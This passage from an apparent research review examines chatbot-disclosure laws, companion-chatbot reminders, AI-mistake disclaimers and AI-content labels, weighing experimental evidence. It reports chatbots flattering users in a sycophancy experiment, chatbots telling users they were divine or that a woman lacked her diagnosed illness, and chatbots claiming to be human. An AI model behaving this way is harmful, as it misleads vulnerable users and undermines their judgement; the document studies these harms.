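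Timing is the easier loophole. A company in a state that sets no deadline for disclosure could wait until the customer is nearly ready to buy, which in 2019 preserved more of the sales. But a court might well decide that a notice at the end of a call isn't clear. The EU prevents this delay by requiring disclosure when the interaction begins. It also treats a notice as inadequate if people can easily overlook it in normal use, but someone has to judge that for each screen and each phone call, as regulators have had to do with cookie banners.

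### The case for letting people prefer humans

Luo and colleagues attributed the lost sales to a bias against machines, since the bot was as competent as a good salesperson. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded that society needs to decide how much efficiency to give up for transparency. Both groups treated a worse result as a reason to hesitate about disclosure.

The usual reply is that people don't have to justify a preference for dealing with humans. Lori Wilson, the Assembly member who wrote AB 410, said that Californians have a right to know "who—or what" they are interacting with. A customer may want someone who can bend a rule or be held responsible for bad advice, or may want to support human jobs. Those reasons can still hold however well a bot sells. Concealing the bot takes the decision away from customers, even those who would have decided badly.

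This is a strong argument against deceiving people, but a weaker one for every notice the law now requires, because it doesn't justify repeating the information to the 98% who already know. A company can still answer prejudice with evidence. Its bot could identify itself and add that it resolves most billing questions in two minutes, if that is true.

The argument also assumes that people can act on the preference. The customers in 2019 could hang up, but someone waiting for a refund may learn that the helpdesk is a bot and have no other way to get help. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), which the governor signed in September, tries to address this. Large companies will have to disclose customer service bots and will be barred from presenting them as human. According to Assemblymember Zbur's office (2026), when a customer asks for a person, the company must make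 a good-faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes.

California's law on AI customer service takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Customers can book a call back, and each violation can cost a company up to $5,000. Suppliers of customer service software are already building the handover to a human into their products, and one of them, Zendesk, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes.

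Companies will have to pay for those employees and may pass the cost on to customers who never ask for one. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) complained that an earlier version covered even free services and allowed no more than five minutes on hold at a time. But the handover also gives researchers a better measure than hang-ups, because companies' records could show how many people ask for a human after learning they are talking to a bot, and whether those people get their problems solved.

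## Reminders and warnings inside chatbot conversations

One disclosure is enough for a helpdesk bot, but laws on companion chatbots also require reminders during long conversations, because lawmakers worry that people will forget they are talking to an AI and grow too attached to it. No published experiment seems to have tested such periodic reminders, although New York has required them since November 2025. The closest experiment tested banners that stayed on the screen throughout a single conversation. A plain AI notice had no detectable effect. Stronger warnings slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot, but didn't reliably change what they thought of their own behaviour.

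### How the twelve state laws differ

New York's rule covers both adults and children. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), a company must clearly tell users of an AI companion that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if the conversation continues, though the opening notice is required only once a day.

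California nearly adopted the same rule. In July 2025, its bill SB 243 still required a notice for everyone at the start and every three hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). The final law, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, and only users whom the company knows to be minors get the three-hour reminders, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025). A 15-year-old who signs up as an adult may therefore never see one. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators changed the bill at the industry's request, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). The law does let people injured by a violation sue for at least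 $1,000 per violation.

The table combines the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* by Gluck and Fryc (2026) with MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) and the texts of individual laws.

| State | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Colorado, Iowa, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| Georgia | Every three hours | Every hour or every three hours (the two trackers disagree) |
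| Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | A notice, but no timed reminder | Every three hours |
| California | A notice only if people might be misled | Every three hours |
| Hawaii | A notice only if people might be misled | A permanent notice, or one at the start and every hour |

Only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force. The other nine take effect in 2027, as Tobey and colleagues report.

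Washington's law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks (Mayer Brown, 2026). This may matter more than the timing of reminders, since a reminder every three hours can't do much if the chatbot claims to be human in between. Several other states have a similar rule, but only for minors.

State laws also differ on whether the reminder must give users something to do. California and Oregon require it to suggest a break, while Washington doesn't, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

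### How often a reminder would appear

Three hours is a long time to talk to a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, which adds up to three hours in about six and a half days.

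Most of those participants had never used a companion chatbot, and people spend much longer with those. The California committee cites an average of around two hours a day on Character.AI, a popular companion service. Even someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would not reach the first reminder, which comes after three hours. Whether users see reminders therefore depends largely on how long a pause has to be before a company may restart the three-hour count.

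The reminders will mostly reach the heaviest users, who may well be the people lawmakers have in mind. Fang and colleagues found that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so the extra time may have resulted from their loneliness rather than caused it.

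Reminders at shorter intervals would reach more people but cause many more interruptions. Two Virginia bills proposed a permanent notice plus a pop-up every 30 minutes. Someone who chats for four hours a day would see about eight pop-ups a day, compared with two notices a day in New York. The students in the app-store experiment, who saw nearly five warnings a day, paid much less attention to them within three weeks. JCOTS recommends a permanent notice and a reminder every two hours to take a break. It concedes that there is little causal evidence about which chatbot features harm people, but argues that waiting for proof delayed the regulation of social media for years.

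### An experiment with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the plain AI notice against two stronger warnings. They recruited people online who had been in one of four kinds of dispute, such as one about excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each person discussed the dispute with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about one. The researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance, and the final sample had 2,610 people.

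The control group saw no banner. A second group saw the notice "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a flattery warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning and a statement that such validation had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how much they thought they had been in the right. They also rated three statements about making amends: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows the difference between each group and the control group as an effect size (d).

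| Outcome | Plain AI notice | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
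| Intention to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain notice had no significant effect on any measure. Both stronger warnings caused small but significant drops in trust, perceived objectivity and the likelihood of using the chatbot again. Neither significantly changed people's belief that they were in the right or their intention to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may offer "a false sense of protection". Their evidence for the change in perception is firmer than their evidence that the chatbot's influence isn't reduced. With the strongest warning, perceived objectivity fell by an estimated 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right fell by an estimated 0.09. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. For the two stronger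 warnings, the confidence intervals for that belief extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the researchers' threshold of 0.15, so the warnings could still have a small useful effect on how people judge themselves. The result for making amends is clearer, at least for the strongest warning, which improved people's intentions by 0.09 at most.

The experiment also had no group that used a non-flattering chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much the flattery affected people. In earlier studies, flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a quarrel than other chatbots did. If that effect was weak in this sample, the warnings could not have reduced it much.

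### Why the warnings may have failed

The researchers offer three explanations, none of which they tested. One is that a warning affects what people think about the chatbot when they reflect on it, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. The data fit this, because neither warning made people feel less understood. It also agrees with older research in which flattery influenced people even when they recognised it as insincere.

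Another explanation is that people accept the warning as true in general but assume it applies to others. Someone in a quarrel may believe that chatbots flatter people who are wrong, but that this time the chatbot agrees because they are right. A warning tied to the conversation might overcome this assumption, for example if the chatbot pointed out that it had heard only one side of the story.

The last explanation is that a warning makes people wrongly believe they understand how the system works, so they rely on it more. This fits the results less well, because people who saw the stronger warnings trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to use it again.

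According to Ibrahim and colleagues, *Inoculating Citizens Against Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) similarly found that warning labels didn't stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that people were harder to persuade once they knew the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The results may differ because people can resist a chatbot that argues against them by keeping their existing view, but have to doubt themselves to resist one that agrees with them.

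All this evidence on quarrels comes from single conversations with one model that was instructed to flatter. A chatbot that flatters only occasionally may influence users less, but its flattery is also harder to spot. Over months of use, people might come to take a warning more seriously or stop noticing it. The participants were also paid and had no existing relationship with the chatbot, whereas the companion laws are meant for people who have formed one.

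Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot instead, so that it offers several perspectives or asks questions before taking a side. New York took a similar approach in 2026 by banning specified chatbot behaviour towards minors.

### The argument that reminders could do harm

In February 2026, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders may be useless or even harmful. Two university articles explain their reasoning: UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026), an interview with Campos-Castillo.

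Their best-supported point is that people who feel close to a chatbot already know it isn't human. Several studies have found this, and also that knowing it doesn't prevent strong attachment. If so, a reminder tells most of these users something they already know. The null result for the plain AI banner is consistent with this, though the people in that experiment had no relationship with the chatbot.

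Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could deepen their attachment by encouraging them to confide in it more. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or gossip about them at school or work. Decades of research show that sharing intimate details strengthens emotional attachment.

Each step in this argument has some support, but nobody has shown that a reminder makes people confide more, so the conclusion is conjecture. It also fits poorly with the first point, because if users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to trust it with a secret. A reminder could still bring the fact to mind at a particular moment, but that might just as easily make them stop typing.

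The concern about distress has better evidence. Some users take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it comes from a machine, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant who had been sharing personal difficulties wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as though there was no one else. An experiment described earlier found that people felt less heard when a reply carried an AI label. A reminder could plausibly have the same effect on someone who is lonely. But the participant felt sad without any mandatory reminder, so the example doesn't show how much a reminder would add.

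Campos-Castillo also fears that telling vulnerable people their companion can't be reached in this reality could lead them to think of suicide as a way to join it. She bases this partly on a young person who expressed that wish in a last message before dying by suicide. Her concern is a reason for care, but no evidence shows that a reminder contributed to any death, and she describes the causes in related cases as unclear.

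The two researchers want studies of the wording and timing of reminders, including when a company should pause them, but they don't want to abolish reminders. They expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. The exact wording would matter to such studies. Higley reports that New York's reminder must add that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", but the law as enacted requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human.

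Under new state laws, minors in Washington should get reminders every hour from 2027, and those in neighbouring Oregon every three hours. Researchers could compare how long the two groups chat, if companies share the data. California's annual reports, which start in July 2027, won't help much because the law limits them to crisis referrals and the companies' protocols on suicide. A company could get a faster answer by randomly varying its own reminders. Google already sends periodic reminders to users under 18, according to JCOTS.

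### Children and people with delusions

Children may be less likely than adults to know that they are talking to a machine. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) justifies its rules partly by the risk that minors will believe they are talking to a human or a sentient being. It gives no figures for how often this happens, and JCOTS describes the evidence on minors and chatbots as limited. Still, a notice is a small burden, and correcting this mistake would be worthwhile even if only a few young children make it.

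Teenagers are more likely to misunderstand what kind of machine a chatbot is. JCOTS cites a 2026 report by McStay and Bakir, who found that most British teenagers think AI companions understand. This confusion isn't limited to the young. According to *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), users struggle to reconcile knowing that a chatbot is programmed with attributing intentions to it. A person can know that a companion isn't human and still think that it misses them. None of the standard reminders contradicts that belief. A reminder that the chatbot has no feelings would, but it might also be the version most likely to upset a lonely user, and some philosophers would dispute the claim.

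Intuitively, reminders might also help people who are losing touch with reality. The California committee describes reports of chatbots that suggested that users were divine beings or that the FBI was watching them. In one case, a woman with schizophrenia stopped taking her medication after using ChatGPT heavily. She said it had told her she didn't have the illness. The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots, according to JCOTS.

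But these people's false beliefs mostly weren't about whether the chatbot was human. Someone who thinks a chatbot is revealing a divine mission could agree that it isn't human and take that as confirmation. A warning that chatbots may endorse false beliefs would be more relevant, although the flattery experiment gives little reason to think it would help much, even among people who are well. The most useful part of a reminder for this group may be the suggestion to take a break, because it could interrupt an hours-long session whatever the person believes about the chatbot. This is also a guess, which clinicians would need to test.

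### "AI can make mistakes"

Most chatbots already display a different kind of warning, a note under the text box that the AI can make mistakes. This is true and useful to a newcomer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether such notices and other cues help people deal with wrong answers. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error.

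General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Those who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its advice about as much as those who didn't. Spearing and colleagues tried to protect people from AI-generated misinformation by drawing attention to its source. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false claims influenced them just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues found much the same pattern. Their participants trusted the chatbot less, but what they took from it changed little.

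The weakness of a general warning is that it applies equally to every answer. Suppose 5 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. A user who takes the warning seriously has to check all 100, or 20 for each error found. Now suppose the notice warns specifically about answers that cite court cases, and that 10 such answers contain 4 of the 5 errors. The user can find those 4 errors by checking 10 answers, or 2.5 for each error found. These numbers are invented, but the advantage of a specific warning grows as models improve and make fewer errors.

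Experiments partly support this approach. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail, which helped them detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Citations also helped in some studies, because they make an answer easier to check. But Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete.

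Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared three measures in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people logic questions from the US law school admission test and problems that required estimating a number from an image. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from a language model, and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some saw it with the parts the model was unsure about highlighted, and others had to work out for themselves which answer the advice supported.

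The measures reduced over-reliance, meaning people followed less of the wrong advice. But they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to follow correct advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the model's advice.

A warning can reduce over-reliance without helping users. If a model is right 80 times out of 100 and a disclaimer makes people reject one answer in ten at random, they will avoid two wrong answers but also reject eight right ones. Whether they end up worse off depends on how good their own answers are. As models improve, random rejection discards more right answers. A study that measures only how often people follow wrong advice will miss this loss.

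### Making people think before they see the answer

A designer can make people do some of the thinking themselves instead of warning them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who made nutrition decisions with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen.

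People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI simply gave its suggestion with an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Answering before seeing the advice may also not be enough. All participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues did this, and many still misjudged when to follow the advice.

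Cognitive forcing also suits some uses of chatbots better than others. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and a hospital can require this. Someone who asks a chatbot what a rash might be often has no answer of their own to write down. Someone who wants to talk about a quarrel might instead write down the other side's view before the chatbot replies. Nobody seems to have tested this on flattering chatbots, although it is close to the questioning style that Ibrahim and colleagues propose.

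A company that competes for users has little commercial reason to adopt a design that users dislike, and a disclaimer costs almost nothing. But a disclaimer may not provide much legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

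## What AI labels do to belief, persuasion and sharing

An AI label on a picture can give people new information because they often can't tell who or what made it as they scroll past, whereas people who open a chatbot usually know they are dealing with AI. Experiments on these labels measure different outcomes, which largely explains why their results seem to conflict. Labels usually make people doubt that a pictured event happened, but they barely make a written argument less persuasive. The simple wording "AI-generated" also has little effect on whether people say they would share a post.

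### Why "AI-generated" doesn't mean "false"

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment that used 24 social media posts. The posts covered every combination of a genuine photograph or an AI-made picture with a true or false claim. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
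| Human-made image | People tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | A previously unknown species has appeared in Chernobyl |
| AI-made image | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham |

An AI label identifies an image as AI-made, but a reader who wants to avoid false claims needs to know whether the post's claim is true. The label helps with that only if AI-made images accompany false claims more often than other images do, and even then it is an imprecise guide. Suppose that 20 of every 100 posts with AI-made images make a false claim (an invented figure). A reader who disbelieves all 100 will avoid 20 false claims but reject 80 true ones.

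Process-based labels such as "AI-generated" describe how content was made, while harm-based labels such as "Misleading" warn that it may deceive. The AI Act and China's rules call for process-based labels. These require less judgement from a platform, which only has to know where an image came from, whereas labelling a post misleading requires someone to check the claim.

Many people take the label "AI-generated" as a hint about whether content is true, not only about how it was made. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments that asked 7,579 Americans what they learned from different labels. "AI-generated" did best at explaining how the content was made. In the second experiment, people also found it more helpful for judging whether the content was true than a label warning that the image "could mislead people". In the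 first, they found it less helpful for this than "False", "Manipulated" or "Artificial", so the result depends on which labels it is compared with.

Some process-based words also sound like accusations. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research by Epstein and colleagues in which people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI content, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that somebody meant to mislead them. According to Wittenberg and colleagues, people also distrust headlines with an AI label, even when the news is true, because they assume that AI made up the whole story.

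### Whether people believe what a picture shows

Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant one post, with or without a label, containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task to distract them, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim. The first experiment, in October 2023, used label wording from real platforms and policies. The second, two months later, used labels that combined statements about how the image was made with a warning that it could mislead people. The table shows how five of the labels changed belief, in standard deviations.

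| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | First | −0.14 |
| "False" | First | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 |
| Altered, and could mislead | Second | −0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | Second | −0.34 |

All the labels reduced belief modestly. A drop of 0.14 means that the average person who saw the label was more sceptical than about 56% of those who saw none. "Manipulated" reduced belief significantly more than "AI-generated", while the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, harm-based wording had no clear advantage. Saying that AI had generated the image reduced belief by an average of 0.18, and warning that the image could mislead reduced belief by 0.14. Labels that did both had large effects, but neither statement increased the effect of the other.

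In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026, *Implied Authenticity Effect?*) showed twelve Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics, to a German sample of 877 Instagram users. Six posts had genuine news photographs and six had fabricated or altered images, nearly all made or edited with AI. One fake showed Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after his real fight against Jake Paul. Participants said whether the event in each picture had really happened. A control group saw no labels. In the other groups, three of the six fakes, chosen at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

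The two labels lowered perceived authenticity by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. That is a drop of about 0.09 when the answers are converted to a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic). A label could therefore move someone from 0.50 to 0.41, leaving them with much of their belief in an event that never happened.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general signal for caution and don't process its exact meaning. Their experiment is a weak test of this idea because the text under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the media, so it compared an AI label with an AI label plus a warning. The result fits the American finding that the extra warning adds a little to the effect.

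A third study, *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025), reports two online experiments on political images. Labels did not change how truthful people thought the images were or whether they said they would engage with them. Labels did make people think that humans had played a smaller part in creating an image, whether or not AI had generated it.

These results do conflict, since all three teams asked about truth in some form. The effect may depend on how much a claim relies on its picture. Wittenberg and colleagues used images that fact-checkers had found misleading, and many of these may have been the only evidence that the event happened. If people already know that a politician gave a speech, learning that a picture of it is synthetic gives them no reason to doubt that the speech happened. These experiments didn't test that explanation, and differences in the questions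 or the images could matter as much.

Moving images may be harder still. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos, because they couldn't reliably tell them apart. Unlike a general warning that fakes exist, a correct label on a particular video would tell viewers that it is fake.

### What happens to images without a label

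When some content carries an AI label, people may assume that unlabelled content is genuine and trust it more. This is called the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe headlines without warnings. This increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief for headlines with warnings.

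Pawelczyk and colleagues found a smaller effect for images. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 0.019 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the direct effect. The rise was 0.024 and statistically significant for genuine news photographs, but only 0.011 for unlabelled fakes, which could easily be chance.

If that pattern is real, the side effect is mostly welcome, because people came to trust real photographs a little more. But the difference between the two increases could also be due to chance, and the researchers call their evidence on this point weak. Critics of partial labelling worry that it makes unlabelled fakes more convincing, and the experiment neither establishes that effect nor rules it out.

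A rough calculation shows how bad the side effect would have to be to cancel the benefit. As a pessimistic assumption, suppose that unlabelled fakes gain the full 0.019 and that labelled fakes lose 0.091, the researchers' preferred estimate. If a platform labels a share *c* of its fakes, average belief in fakes falls as long as:

0.091 × *c* > 0.019 × (1 − *c*)

This holds when *c* is above about 17%. With the estimate of 0.011 for unlabelled fakes, the threshold is about 11%. So labels can reduce overall belief in fakes even if most fakes are unlabelled, but a platform that labels very few could increase it.

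The calculation assumes that the side effect stays the same size however many labels people see. In the experiment, half of the fakes had labels. If labels were rare, fewer people would learn to expect them. But if people hear that the law requires labels, they may read more into a missing one. The average also counts all fakes equally, although someone trying to swing an election has more reason to avoid a label than someone making a funny picture of the Pope.

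Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether labelling only some content makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two survey experiments with 11,044 participants, found that it did. Sanderson and colleagues found a total effect close to zero, which they attributed to two influences that cancelled out. Seeing labelled images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic by comparison, but it also made people more sceptical in general.

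Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when AI-made images had labels, people were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. For example, a genuine photograph of a flood in one country can accompany a false claim about another country. No law on AI labels would require a notice on that photograph, and the post would look more trustworthy than before even if the platform labelled every AI-made image.

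Pennycook and colleagues found that unmarked headlines no longer gained credibility when true headlines had a "Verified" mark. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a similar label for pictures, such as "Human-made". But "Verified" meant that someone had checked the claim, while "Human-made" would describe only the picture. The flood photograph would qualify for the label, which might make the false claim beside it seem even more credible.

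### True posts with an AI label

Labels also reduce belief in true claims. In the experiments with 11,044 people, respondents were less willing to believe and share political posts with labelled AI images, even when the claims were correct. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found that people hesitated more over true claims when the accompanying AI image had a label.

Losing belief in a true claim can be reasonable. If someone believes that a bridge has collapsed only because of a picture, they should become less confident when they learn that the picture is synthetic, even if the bridge did collapse. The mistake is to discount good evidence as well, such as a reliable news agency's report of the collapse that is illustrated with an AI image. Experiments that measure only whether belief falls can't distinguish these cases.

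*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample of the experiments on text. It surveyed 3,861 people in Britain from a panel that recruits at random from postal addresses. Most other experiments rely on people who volunteer for online surveys, so this one better shows how the general public would react. Everyone read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report.

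The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It didn't change people's concern about online misinformation in general, which is reassuring for anyone who fears that labels will make people distrust all news.

Participants who first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI marked the article down less than those who didn't. The published figures imply a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to increase the penalty, and they suggest that it made AI seem more normal. If so, part of the penalty may have come from unfamiliarity with AI in mid-2024 and could have shrunk since.

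In a spring 2024 experiment in China, 433 people rated health posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media site. A red notice labeling the text as AI-generated lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. It raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points, which left the two almost equally believable.

If that result held in general, AI labels on health advice would do serious harm. The proposed explanation is that many Chinese people see AI as objective and advanced, so the label made false claims that sounded factual seem more authoritative. True posts supposedly suffered because people also see AI as cold and poor at explaining things. But it is hard to see why each attitude would affect only one kind of post. The experiment used just four false posts, and the increase in their credibility is far larger than the effects in the other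 experiments. The finding is also not consistent across Chinese studies. Li and Yang of Beijing Normal University tested labels on accurate and inaccurate texts in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy, Message Credibility*. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Li and Yang found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or sharing intentions. The experiment that found the reversal should be repeated with more posts before anyone bases a policy on it.

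### Why a label doesn't weaken an argument

Research on persuasion shows most clearly that people can recognise AI content without resisting it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans for their opinion on one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy and gave their opinion again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected factual errors. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label.

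The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it. But neither label significantly changed how much people's opinions moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% of people who saw no label thought that AI had written the message, 39% thought that a human had, and the rest weren't sure. Among people who saw the AI label, 94.6% identified the author as AI. Most people therefore learned from the label that AI had written the message, but the message changed their minds about the policy just as much as it did for people who saw no label.

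The estimate is also fairly precise. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the messages' persuasive effect by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that range, the messages would have kept more than four-fifths of their effect.

A photograph is evidence because a camera was present when something happened, so without a camera that evidence is lost. An argument for importing cheaper medicines doesn't depend on its author in the same way, because readers can judge the reasons for themselves. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that logical and factual messages are credible whoever writes them. They expect a larger penalty if AI writes personal stories in a human voice. That seems right, since a story about losing a job is much weaker testimony if the job loss never happened.

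People who find a labelled argument convincing aren't necessarily making a mistake, because a good argument should convince them. But governments can't count on labels to make AI-written propaganda less persuasive, since propaganda can also consist of selected facts and plausible reasoning.

The results may not apply to every political message. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the messages could change opinions. The label also called the AI model an "expert", which could have added authority and hidden a negative effect that a plain "AI-generated" label would have. Age was the only personal characteristic that clearly affected responses to the labels. Older participants responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

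Wang and colleagues found something similar in Britain, where the label made the article seem less accurate but did not change support for universal basic income. This is weaker evidence about persuasion because everyone in the experiment read an article, so there is no way to tell whether reading it changed anyone's opinion. There may have been no effect for the label to reduce.

Warnings about chatbot flattery had a similar pattern of effects. But people became harder to persuade when a banner revealed that a chatbot had been told to change their opinion. Knowing a message's purpose may help people resist it more than knowing which tool produced it, so a label naming the campaign behind a message might help more than one naming the software. The experiments on written messages didn't compare the two.

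### Sharing a post and checking its source

Process-based and harm-based labels differ more in their effects on sharing than in their effects on belief. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, "AI-generated" lowered people's stated likelihood of sharing a post by only 0.04 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False", which don't mention AI, all reduced it. In the second experiment the differences between labels were smaller, and the plain AI label again had no significant effect (−0.07).

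Adding detail to a label doesn't seem to change how much people engage with an image. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) compared basic, moderate and very detailed labels on AI-generated images. The 105 participants found detailed labels more transparent, but were no more or less inclined to engage with the images. The subject of the image mattered more, with higher engagement when the stakes were low. A study this small could miss a modest effect, but Sanderson and colleagues also found no change in intended engagement with political images.

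The exception is the experiments with 11,044 people, where labels reduced willingness to share. The results may conflict less than they appear to, because the confidence interval for the plain AI label in the second American experiment runs from −0.18 to 0.04, which allows for a small reduction in sharing. Larger samples are better at detecting effects of that size.

Whether it matters that people still share labelled images depends on the label's aim. People share pictures that are funny or beautiful, or that will annoy people they want to annoy, and the pictures needn't be real for that. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a label meant only to inform people should perhaps not affect sharing. If the label stays on the post, the next viewer gets the same information. But if a fake could start a riot, it would be a poor result for viewers to learn how it was made and keep sharing it.

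The experiments offer no evidence that AI labels prompt people to check a post before they believe it. The plain AI label had practically no effect on whether Americans said they would look for more information about a post (−0.03 and −0.02). Taken together, all the labels made people slightly less likely to say they would. In Britain, the label reduced interest in learning more about universal basic income by 0.096 points on a four-point scale.

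A post can make a true claim even when its image is labelled as AI-generated. People who learn that the image is fake may reasonably feel there is nothing left to look up, but if they lose interest in a true claim, they end up knowing less than someone who spent a minute checking it.

Nearly all of this evidence is what people say they would do. Wittenberg and colleagues expect such answers to correlate with real behaviour but not match it fully. Unlike answering a survey question, sharing a real post puts a person's reputation with friends at stake. A person might therefore be more careful with a labelled post in real life than in a survey, or might share it without reading the label.

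### What a survey can't show about a moving feed

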